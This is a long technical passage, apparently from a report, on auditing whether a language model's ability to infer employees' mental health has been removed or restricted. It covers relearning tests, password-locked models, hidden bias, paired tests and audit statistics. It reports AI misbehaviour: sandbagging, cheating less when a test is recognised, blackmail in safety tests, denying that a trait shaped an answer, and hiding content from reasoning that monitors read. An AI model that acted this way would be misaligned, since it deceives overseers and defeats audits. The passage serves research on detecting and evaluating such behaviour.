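Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a way to test whether unlearned facts are still in a model's weights. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of separate historical events. After a model had unlearned all of them, they retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Because the retraining facts give no clues to the others, any improvement on the remaining fifth must come from information still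 in the weights.

Their definition of removal is strict. Suppose Y is the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, θ stands for the original weights, and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, the weights after unlearning should look no different, apart from chance variation, from those of a model that had learned a different date.

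The researchers tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, retraining on 628 questions and testing on 157 others. They summarised each result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's score after retraining) / (original model's score after the same retraining)

For facts that the model had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method. If the original model scored 70%, for example, the unlearned one would score about 62% or more after retraining. The methods included RMU, which had looked thorough when its developers tested it with probes. In one experiment, the researchers applied RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy fell to 25% on questions it was still meant to answer, yet retraining brought back much of what it was meant to forget.

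A recovery rate should be compared with what guessing would produce. The questions had four options, so a model that knew nothing could still have a rate of 25% or more. Deeb and Roger tested this with invented birthdays. They took a model that had never seen the birthdays and trained it on four-fifths of the list, and it scored at most 31.2% on the rest.

They then taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and made it unlearn them. Two of the three methods now had recovery rates below 35%, close to what a model without the information might achieve. Facts added late in training therefore seem easier to remove than facts from the original training. This is a reason for caution about unlearning studies that use invented people, including the work on invented authors described earlier. A general-purpose model learns to infer traits during its original training, so this capability is probably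 among the harder ones to remove.

The tester also has to try several training settings. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights, and kept the best result. With a wider search, they also recovered information from a model that other researchers had trained to resist fine-tuning. A tester who tried only one setting might have declared that model safe.

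### Relearning a skill

The method doesn't carry over directly to trait inference. Deeb and Roger point out that they cannot test whether a skill such as coding has been removed, because practice on some problems helps with others. Inferring depression is also such a skill, so a model would probably improve with practice whether or not it had the capability before.

The tester should therefore give the same training to a model that never had the capability, as the GRAM study did with its filtered models.

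The result also depends on how many labelled examples the test uses. With too few, even an intact capability might not show. With thousands, every model may learn the skill from scratch, and the test can no longer distinguish models that kept the capability from those that lost it. It makes sense to test with the number a determined employer could collect, perhaps a few hundred messages from staff who had filled in a health questionnaire, as well as several smaller numbers and one much larger one.

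The table gives invented results for such a test. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the depressed person the higher score, so guessing would give 50%.

| Labelled messages | Ordinary model | Restricted model A | Restricted model B | Model that never had the capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 80% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| **30** | 81% | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| **300** | 82% | 80% | 67% | 66% |
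| **3,000** | 84% | 83% | 81% | 81% |

Before fine-tuning, A and B look equally safe. With 30 messages, A reaches 74%, while the model that never had the capability is still below that with 300. The capability was only hidden in A, and an employer could restore it with less than a tenth of the data needed to teach it from scratch. B improves no faster than the model without the capability, which is the best result a provider can hope for. In the last row the models score nearly the same, so a tester who skipped the smaller amounts and fine-tuned only on 3,000 messages would have learned very little.

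Even B's curve doesn't prove that the capability is gone, because another learning rate or a better set of examples might bring it back sooner. Even if it is gone, an employer with 3,000 labelled messages could build a depression detector from B or any other open model, so the provider can claim only that B gives the employer no head start.

The last column is the hardest to obtain. To keep the cost down, a provider might have to train smaller comparison models and assume that the result also holds for larger ones. Filtering the training data, as in the experiment proposed in the previous section, also might not keep the capability out of the comparison models.

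### Password-locked models

A relearning test can also miss a capability that is there. To check for this, Greenblatt and colleagues built models with known hidden capabilities. They fine-tuned each model to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the hidden performance without the password. They could measure how much each attempt had missed by comparing the result with the model's performance when given the password.

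These password-locked models closely resemble an assistant trained on setting pairs, with the clinic's signal as the password. Greenblatt and colleagues got similar results when the trigger was a difference in formatting instead of a password.

For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning a locked model on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because the model learns less from a single letter than from a full answer. Testing whether a model can still infer depression might therefore take fewer examples if they were written assessments, like those from the clinic's assistant, than if they were only labels of "depressed" or "not depressed".

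Fine-tuning on one locked subject often restored performance on others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password. A provider that lets customers fine-tune a restricted model should therefore repeat its tests afterwards, even if the customer's examples have nothing to do with health. However, fine-tuning on subjects that had never been locked did little to undo the locks on the others.

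The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When a weaker model supplied the examples and many of the answers were wrong, the locked model never reached its full performance, however many it saw. A tester whose depression labels are unreliable could therefore underestimate what the model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training without examples, by rewarding correct answers. This recovered most of the ability to write and criticise code, but it worked poorly on maths when the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

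The locks in these experiments may be unusually weak, since the researchers had added them by fine-tuning at the end. In a test with very small models, locks that had been there from the start of training took two to four times as much data to undo. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. (Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test.)

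Later work has found ways to undo a lock with fewer resources. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models by editing activations, without changing any weights. Fine-tuning is still the most widely adopted method, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

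*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a harder test model, designed to keep further training from recovering its hidden capability. When the password is missing and the task looks difficult, a separate classifier makes the model return a fixed, safe answer. Fine-tuning such a model could produce a flat performance curve even if the capability is intact, so a tester should check how the restriction works before trusting the curve.

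A provider can use the same idea to check its own tester. It could lock a copy of the ordinary model so that the copy infers depression only when given a password, then give the tester both that copy and the model that supposedly lacks the capability, without saying which is which. If the tester cannot find the capability in the locked copy, failing to find it in the other model is little evidence that it is absent there.

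| Result | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Shrivastava and Holtzman: probes predict many refused answers | Refusal training can leave related information readable in the activations | That the model had already formed each answer, or that it infers traits from what a person writes |
| Chen and colleagues: probes read four user traits with 91% to 98% accuracy | The traits are readable from activations in conversations written to reveal them, and shifting those activations changes answers | That the model had added anything to what the words gave away |
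| Garg: words alone predict the same traits about as well | High accuracy is weak evidence without a wording-only control | That the model has no picture of its user |
| Agarwalla and Sayer: simple classifiers detect traits in Reddit comments | Ordinary writing contains some evidence of these traits | What a chatbot's activations contain |
| Liu and colleagues: race is near chance in one set of activations but not in another | A probe result applies only to the activations tested | That the model uses recorded race when it writes a summary |
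| Deeb and Roger: retraining recovers at least 88% of performance on unlearned facts | Three unlearning methods mostly hid facts from the original training | How much of a skill, such as trait inference, would return |
| Greenblatt and colleagues: a few good examples often unlock a hidden capability | Fine-tuning can easily undo a restriction that depends on a signal in the prompt | That fine-tuning would reveal every hidden capability |

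## Checking whether an unspoken inference still shapes the answer

Probes and relearning tests show what a model could infer about the employee who wakes at four, but not whether the inference changes anything for her. Suppose her manager asks the personnel assistant to draft a reference. The assistant never mentions her mood, but it calls her "reliable" where it would otherwise have written "outstanding". Nobody could detect this silent use of the inference by reading the reference.

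### Why refusal training misses it

The refusal-training loss described earlier scores one reply at a time. "Reliable" and "outstanding" are both normal words in a reference, and neither names a condition, so a grader has no reason to mark either down. The fault lies in how this reference differs from the one the model would have written without the remark about sleep, which the grader never sees.

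A provider could build this comparison into the training data by writing each message with and without the signs of distress and training the model to produce the same reference for both. Ordinary training data rarely include such pairs. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) points out that common datasets of human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of two dialects alike.

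### Judgements based on dialect

Hofmann and colleagues asked 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, to judge the writers of texts in African American English and standard American English. The prompts did not mention race. One dataset paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard translations. In hypothetical trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of African American English speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers.

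The researchers also compared GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, with its predecessor GPT-3, which had no such training. They rated the adjectives each model associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group, the average rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. When the prompt contained only the dialect, the average was −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, which could easily be a chance difference. The training seems to have improved what the model said about African Americans but not how it judged their speech.

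These models are old, and the two versions of GPT may have differed in other ways. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) made a cleaner comparison, testing Llama 3 70B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The trained model agreed with openly racist associations 8.1% of the time, down from 49.6%. But when it had to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", it made the biased match 91.4% of the time, up from 64.1%. It seems to have interpreted the two words as colours, which may have kept its safeguards from applying. When the test used distinctively Black and White names instead, the trained model made the biased match 38.5% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, so this kind of training doesn't always leave the hidden bias in place.

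### Answers that follow an inferred identity

Chen and colleagues changed a chatbot's answers by shifting its activations. Other researchers have tested whether answers also change when nobody intervenes. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same factual questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. In some subject areas, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered more than half of the questions differently for Black and White users, or for women and men. The differences could be small, though; the largest average gap in recommended starting salary was just over $400. Some users may have stated their identity earlier in the conversation, so some of the differences may not have come from an inference.

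*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports little bias in hiring decisions when models were given plain résumés and told not to discriminate. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing names did not eliminate the bias, because the models could infer race from a candidate's college. In their written reasoning, the models justified their decisions in neutral-sounding terms throughout.

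Asking the model whether it used a trait doesn't work either. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) had chatbots recommend universities and neighbourhoods, then asked them whether the user's race had influenced the list. When the user had only implied their race, the chatbots said yes at most 7.7% of the time. For non-White users, the recommendations leaned towards places with more people of the user's race even when the chatbot denied it.

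Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, link such shifts in a model's answers to its activations. They wrote matched conversations with and without hints of a user's race, gender or age, and asked five small models to recommend films. The more a hint changed the activations in certain layers, the more the recommendations tended to change, with correlations of up to 0.87. The link was weak for hints that had no effect on the recommendations. Removing the relevant direction from the activations often reduced the shift more than telling the model to ignore demographics did. That instruction sometimes made the stereotyping worse.

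None of these studies concerns mood. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, a 2025 benchmark, comes closer. It compares hedged and confident answers in job interviews, and models scored the hedged ones lower. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) had five models choose between candidates who differed only in whether they declared a disability, defined to include depression and anxiety. All five most often chose the candidate who declared none. But these candidates had stated their status, so the models did not have to infer it.

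There is also evidence that emotion in a prompt often makes little difference. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put an emotional sentence before questions from six benchmarks. Accuracy usually changed only slightly, though the effect varied more on questions about social situations. But getting a sum right is quite different from deciding whom to promote, and there seems to be no published test of whether an employee's inferred mood affects a personnel decision.

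### Anthropic's study of emotion in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed work on how emotion affects a model internally. A team at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average across emotions, which gave a direction in activation space for that emotion.

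Researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Formatting tables scored 1,374, for example, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" direction to Claude's internal activations while it processed an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. The directions therefore affect what the model does, and they also changed how often it behaved badly in safety tests, such as by resorting to blackmail.

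The study shows that Claude represents other people's emotions too. During a user's message, the directions mostly reflected the user's apparent emotion, and just before the reply they reflected the emotional tone of Claude's upcoming response. In one test, a user said their marriage had been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. Claude's later layers still differed between the two versions while it processed the description of the party. An employee's remark about sleep might similarly affect how a model processes the rest of her message.

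The directions did not keep a lasting record of any one person's mood, although the model can look back at earlier text. The interventions changed Claude's own preferences and conduct, which is different from changing its decisions about a user. Adding a direction artificially shows that it can alter an answer, but not how much it does so in ordinary use. A tester has to compare the personnel assistant's decisions to find out whether it treats a distressed employee differently.

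### The paired test

The tester writes two versions of an employee's file with the same relevant facts but different emotional or health cues. Both might include the message "The figures will be two days late. Could someone else take the Leeds pitch?" One version continues, "I'm up at four most nights and not much company at the moment." The other continues, "I'm on the slow train most nights and it's not much of a service at the moment." The employee's original message would be a poor choice because it mentions that she can't follow a spreadsheet by lunchtime, which is relevant to her work as well as her health.

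Small differences in wording can mislead the tester. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, and five models estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the men. But the male versions also had adjectives such as "decisive" where the female ones had "empathetic". The researchers repeated the test on 300 résumés with the same descriptions in both versions. Changing only the name, title and pronouns still led to higher estimates for the men in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

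The tester should also try several kinds of cue, because an assistant that misses a subtle cue could pass a test that relies on it. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time when they stated their race, but only 9.7% of the time from dialect. The tester should use the employer's real prompt, since Karvonen and Marks found that bias could appear only after they added realistic detail.

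A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the tester needs many samples of each version. For each file i, the difference is

dᵢ = (share of replies recommending promotion with the distress cue) − (share without it)

The result is the average difference D over all N files, with a 95% confidence interval of

D ± 1.96 · s / √N

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. N counts files, not replies, because 20 replies about one employee don't show how the assistant treats other employees.

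Here is an example with invented numbers. The tester prepares 200 files and samples 20 replies to each version:

| | Slow train | Up at four |
|---|---|---|
| **Replies** | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| **Promotion recommended** | 1,840 | 1,660 |
| **Share** | 46.0% | 41.5% |

The average difference is −4.5 percentage points. If s is 18 points, the interval is −4.5 ± 2.5, or −7.0 to −2.0. Zero is outside the interval, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Employees get about a tenth fewer recommendations when the remark about sleep is included, even if no reply mentions their mood.

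With only 50 files and the same average and spread, the interval would run from −9.5 to 0.5. It would include zero, but also a loss of about one recommendation in five. A tester who reported "no significant difference" would be crediting the assistant for a result that came from the small sample. It is better to set a tolerance in advance, say 2 points either way, and pass the assistant only if the whole interval falls within it.

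To check the method, the tester can run the slow-train version twice and compare the two sets of results, which should show an average difference close to zero. This comparison also helps to reveal effects that cancel out. For example, an assistant might hold back distressed managers and favour distressed designers out of sympathy. The average difference would then be near zero, but the individual differences would vary much more than in the check.

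*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version with one reply per file version, and counts only the pairs in which the decision changes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 of 1,000 pairs change against the distressed employee and 25 change in her favour. McNemar's test gives (60 − 25)² / (60 + 25), or about 14.4, well above the usual threshold of 3.84. The researchers also check whether the model cites the trait as a reason. In their test of loan decisions, a sentence saying the applicant belonged to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 points, but the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed.

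References and appraisals need a score instead of a yes or no. People who don't know which version produced a reference could rate how strongly it recommends the employee, and the tester could then analyse the ratings in the same way.

### Which effects the rule should allow

If the tester ran the paired test on the assistant's replies to the employee herself, it would probably find that the assistant was gentler when she seemed distressed. This is silent use too, and most people would want it. The workplace rule proposed earlier lets signs of distress affect the tone of these replies but not summaries or rankings, so the tester should expect a different result for each kind of output:

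| Output | Allowed effect of unstated distress | What the paired test should find |
|---|---|---|
| **Reply to the employee** | Gentler wording | A difference in warmth, but the same information and the same answer to her request |
| **Summary or draft that a manager reads** | None | No difference beyond the tolerance |
| **Shortlist, reference or promotion advice** | None, whether it helps or harms her | No difference beyond the tolerance |
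| **Reply to a mention of suicide** | The emergency procedure | A clear difference |

The second row includes letters that the assistant drafts for a manager to send to the employee. If a draft is unusually gentle, the manager could infer what the summary left out. The same applies to the assistant's own replies if managers can read the logs.

The third row rules out treating the employee differently, whether out of kindness or coldness. An assistant might leave her off a demanding project to spare her the strain, but she would lose the opportunity just as she would if it had rated her lower. If she needs lighter work, she can ask for it, or occupational health can recommend it.

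Kantharuban and colleagues argue that models should be open about using a person's identity and should let users control this. This is difficult in the workplace, because an assistant that explained its gentle tone would have to state the inference that the rule forbids. The employer could instead tell everyone in advance that the assistant adjusts its tone, and let them turn this adjustment off.

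If the rule allowed no effects at all, the assistant could still be polite to everyone, but it would have to answer someone in obvious distress in the same tone as a request for a new keyboard. It might also become worse at noticing danger. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from a user who felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and wanted more. When they raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" direction became more active in later layers, even though the user sounded happy. A provider that suppressed everything related to emotion might weaken that response.

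A serving system may be able to remove the effect from only some outputs. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 points by adjusting activations along the race and gender directions to a midpoint between the groups. A system could make a similar adjustment for mood when the assistant writes a shortlist, but not when it replies to employees. Nobody seems to have tested this, and making a model less aware of a trait can backfire. For example, Sun and colleagues reduced biased word matches in a smaller Llama model from 97.3% to 71.2% by making it more aware of race.

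For shortlists, an employer can more simply give the assistant only work records, not employees' messages. The paired test is still worth running, because a record of absences or late starts can also suggest an illness.

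## Verifying the restriction as a whole

A provider that says only that its model "follows the workplace rule" tells a buyer very little, because the phrase could mean several things. An auditor first has to find out which claim the provider is making. The table lists the possible claims roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
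| **The model usually withholds the inference at work** | Replies to many workplace requests, with an upper bound on the violation rate | Outputs, under the employer's real system prompt |
| **It still makes the inference where the rule allows it** | Replies to the same messages in the clinic | Outputs, under both setting signals |
| **The inference does not affect decisions** | Pairs of files that differ only in the signs of distress | Many outputs for each file, and control over what the files contain |
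| **The restricted parameters did not run** | Routing logs that match separate monitors | Logs, and the software that produces them |
| **The capability is absent** | Relearning tests against a model that never had it, supported by probes | Weights |

The order is rough because a strong claim doesn't always include the weaker ones. Private experts can stay off during every workplace request while the original model still names depression in a summary. And if a provider proves that its weights lack the capability, a clinic using the same weights can't have it either. A provider that serves both customers with one model should therefore aim to show that the model withholds the inference at work, makes it in the clinic and keeps it out of decisions.

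Routing logs are also evidence only if the auditor can trust the systems behind them. For their logs, Huang and Singh list the login and policy services, the routing code, the signed records of which weights are loaded, the separation of caches, and the monitors themselves. An employer that runs its own servers controls most of these, so its logs wouldn't reassure an employee who distrusted it. Tools need their own permissions too, because a personnel assistant with the private experts off might still be able to call a separate program that scores staff wellbeing.

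### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose an auditor sends the personnel assistant 3,000 workplace requests and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of finding none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 trials, the bound is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such audits would find at least one violation. But a rate of 0.1% still means 1,000 violations in a million conversations with one request each. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about 3 million clean trials.

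This is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which also covers audits that do find violations. One violation in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound to 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the interval to language models, points out that the lower bound is zero when an auditor sees no failures. The result therefore can't distinguish a model that fails once in 10,000 requests from one that never fails.

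### Why variants count for less

Few auditors write 3,000 unrelated requests. They usually write templates, such as "Summarise this message from [name], who [sign of distress] and needs [request]", and fill in the blanks. Suppose the 3,000 trials come from 300 templates with ten variants each. If the assistant handles one variant properly, it will probably handle the other nine properly as well, so those nine add less information than nine new templates would. The standard correction is

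effective trials = k · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here k is the number of templates, m is the number of variants of each, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two variants of the same template. If ρ is 0, the results are unrelated, and if it is 1, all ten variants of a template pass or fail together. The denominator is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of the average result. Each trial is correlated with the m − 1 others from its template, and each of those adds ρ to the factor.

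With ρ = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 3,000 trials are then worth about 545 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 0.55%, or 5,500 violations in a million conversations. (Putting the effective number into the earlier formula is an approximation, but a reasonable one for planning.)

Adding variants hardly helps, as these designs show. All of them assume no violations and a correlation of 0.5:

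| Design | Trials | Effective trials | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| **300 templates, 10 variants** | 3,000 | 545 | 0.55% |
| **300 templates, 100 variants** | 30,000 | 594 | 0.50% |
| **1,000 templates, 3 variants** | 3,000 | 1,500 | 0.20% |
| **3,000 templates, 1 variant** | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.10% |

The auditor can't estimate ρ from a clean audit, because every result is the same. The estimate has to come from other data, such as results from an earlier version of the model that failed more often.

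Failures can also cluster on a single detail within a template. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on maths problems with interchangeable names and numbers. In one template for each model, a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of the failures. One model kept failing when 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. A personnel assistant might similarly fail on one phrase, such as "not myself lately", and a test of ten random variants could easily miss it.

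The researchers dealt with this by sampling failure-prone values more often and then correcting for the oversampling. In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer model runs for the same precision. An auditor can use the same method. If messages about sleep appear five times as often in the test as in real use, each violation on such a message counts as one-fifth of a violation.

Sending the same request repeatedly also helps to find requests that can fail, which matters if a manager can keep pressing "regenerate". It adds little to an estimate of the overall failure rate. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports that increasing the runs per prompt from 5 to 150 hardly changed a Qwen model's overall rate of unsafe replies, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but raised the number of prompts that had failed at least once from 771 to 1,554. *Evaluating LLM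 Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) suggests that 20 to 50 runs per prompt are usually enough for a stable estimate. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the verdict from a single run of Llama 3.1 8B differed from the majority verdict of 20 runs for 7.5% of prompts.

All these bounds are valid only if the grader catches every violation. If it catches only 90%, the auditor should divide the bound by 0.9, which turns 0.55% into 0.61%. The auditor can measure the catch rate by mixing replies with known violations into the ones to be graded.

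### Auditing a personnel assistant

Suppose a provider uses the same weights for the clinic and the employer and has trained the model on setting pairs. The provider claims that the assistant withholds inferences about mood and mental health at work, makes them in the clinic and doesn't let them affect decisions. The auditor gets an account under each setting signal and a copy of the employer's system prompt. Before testing, the auditor writes down the rule, the grading instructions and the tolerances so nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

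The table gives invented results:

| Test | What the auditor sends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Restricted requests** | 3,000 workplace requests from 300 templates | No violations |
| **Clinic** | 400 patient messages that clinicians agree the assistant should flag | 372 flagged, compared with 380 before the restriction |
| **Allowed requests at work** | 400 requests, such as putting a stated condition in a leave request | 12 wrongly refused |
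| **Decisions** | 200 pairs of files, with 20 replies to each version | A difference of −0.6 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 0.5 |
| **Near the boundary** | 200 requests that come close to asking for a forbidden inference | 9 violations |
| **Long conversations** | 100 conversations of 60 messages | 3 conversations with a violation |
| **Other languages** | 300 requests in each of nine languages | 6 violations, all in one language |

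The clinic's assistant flagged 93% of the messages, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many messages. The restricted model missed 18 messages that the original flagged and flagged 10 that the original missed, a difference that chance could explain. The interval for decisions falls within the tolerance of 2 points either way, so the assistant also passes that test.

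In this example, the assistant does worse on requests near the boundary. These include a message from an employee who says they are "exhausted", which is a physical state, and one from an employee who says she is furious about the rota. The assistant may repeat either remark when the employee asks it to, without adding a diagnosis. The violations occur when managers ask whether someone is "up to it". The assistant should answer from the work record, but nine times it mentions strain or low mood.

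Long conversations need their own test because signs of distress can build up. An employee might mention poor sleep in one message and a cancelled lunch 30 messages later, and neither would suggest much by itself. A low violation rate per request also adds up. If 0.1% of requests led to a violation and the errors were independent, 4.9% of conversations with 50 requests would contain at least one. The auditor should therefore count the conversations that contain a violation, not the individual requests. If three in a sample of 100 conversations do, the true rate could be nearly 8% because the sample is small.

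To test ten languages with the original 3,000 trials, the auditor could write each of the 300 templates once in every language. A clean result would then bound the violation rate at about 1% per language. Using 30 templates of ten variants in each language would also take 3,000 trials, but it would give only about 55 effective trials per language, and a clean result would still allow a violation rate of more than 5%. Native speakers should write the messages, since idioms for distress vary. The setting signal also needs testing in each language, because its effect on refusals can differ.

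Combining all the tests for violations would give a rate of 0.3% (18 in 6,000 trials) and hide the two serious weaknesses. The results support the provider's claims about the clinic and about decisions. They also support its claim that the model withholds inferences, but only for straightforward requests in short conversations, and in nine of the ten languages tested. If the provider trains the model on the failures, the auditor should repeat the test with new templates, because passing the old ones might show only that the model has learned them.

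### When a test becomes a setting

A model that behaves differently in a clinic and a workplace might also behave differently in a test, even if the provider doesn't intend it to. If test messages look artificial, the model can use that to distinguish the test from a real workplace, and the audit then measures how it behaves in tests rather than in the workplace.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that several properties that make AI systems easier to monitor are weakening. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the institute's figures. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, the notes a model writes before it answers.

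A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2's activations linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts. According to cheema, Anthropic's published results give little information about how much this changed the model's behaviour or in which direction.

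Small changes to a task can affect how some models behave. In the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that it belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The blogger calls the experiment tentative.

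Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, and true and false descriptions moved them in opposite directions.

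None of this work concerned trait inference, but an auditor could borrow the method by sending the personnel assistant the same requests in three versions: one with no notice, one saying the test checks whether it infers employees' health, and one saying the test checks how concisely it writes. If the violation rate differs between versions, the assistant's idea of the test's purpose affects the result. Equal rates would not rule out that the assistant recognised the test every time, so the messages also have to be realistic.

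An auditor who finds no mention of depression in the model's reasoning still needs the paired files, because the model may have inferred it without writing it down. 凤凰网 reports that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Without writing out steps, GPT-6 Astra also solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. Choosing people for a shortlist probably takes far less unwritten reasoning than that.

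### Replaying real conversations

Building tests from real conversations can make them more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of these replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of conversations from real use and 99% to 100% of traditional tests.

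The replays were also useful for forecasting. The researchers used them to estimate the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for several GPT-5 models. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the replays correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4 they underestimated the rate of one behaviour by a factor of 21, mainly because the replay system differed from the real one. An employer that treated a replayed rate as precise could therefore be badly wrong.

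The study excluded business customers' conversations, which would include those with a personnel assistant. An employer could run the replays on its own systems with messages from consenting staff, and give the auditor only the counts. Outside auditors could use public chats instead. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of public chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Few public chats resemble a request for leave, so the error for a personnel assistant might be larger.

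Testing a voice assistant on real staff is legally riskier. The European Commission accepts that the AI Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, but this exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, even with volunteers. The employer would therefore have to comply with the ban during the trial or use one of the Act's special testing schemes.

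### Is it the same model?

An auditor who tests a model through an interface can't tell whether employees get the same model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could secretly substitute another model, for instance to save money. A dishonest provider could also recognise test requests and send only those to the advertised model, or mix replies from both. The auditor's requests should therefore come from ordinary accounts and look like ordinary work.

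Several methods can detect a substitution from text alone. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where it tends to give the same answer every time, even when that answer is wrong, and they use the pattern of answers as a fingerprint. In controlled tests, this caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine endpoints. They then checked 28 endpoints on six platforms and found that seven didn't match the model they were supposed to serve. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents.

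Substitution is harder to catch if it affects only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a 200-request test that detected substitution affecting 10% of requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. When there was no substitution, it raised a false alarm up to 6.9% of the time. At that rate, an auditor who ran the test every month would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm a year, so auditors should run a second test before drawing conclusions from an alarm.

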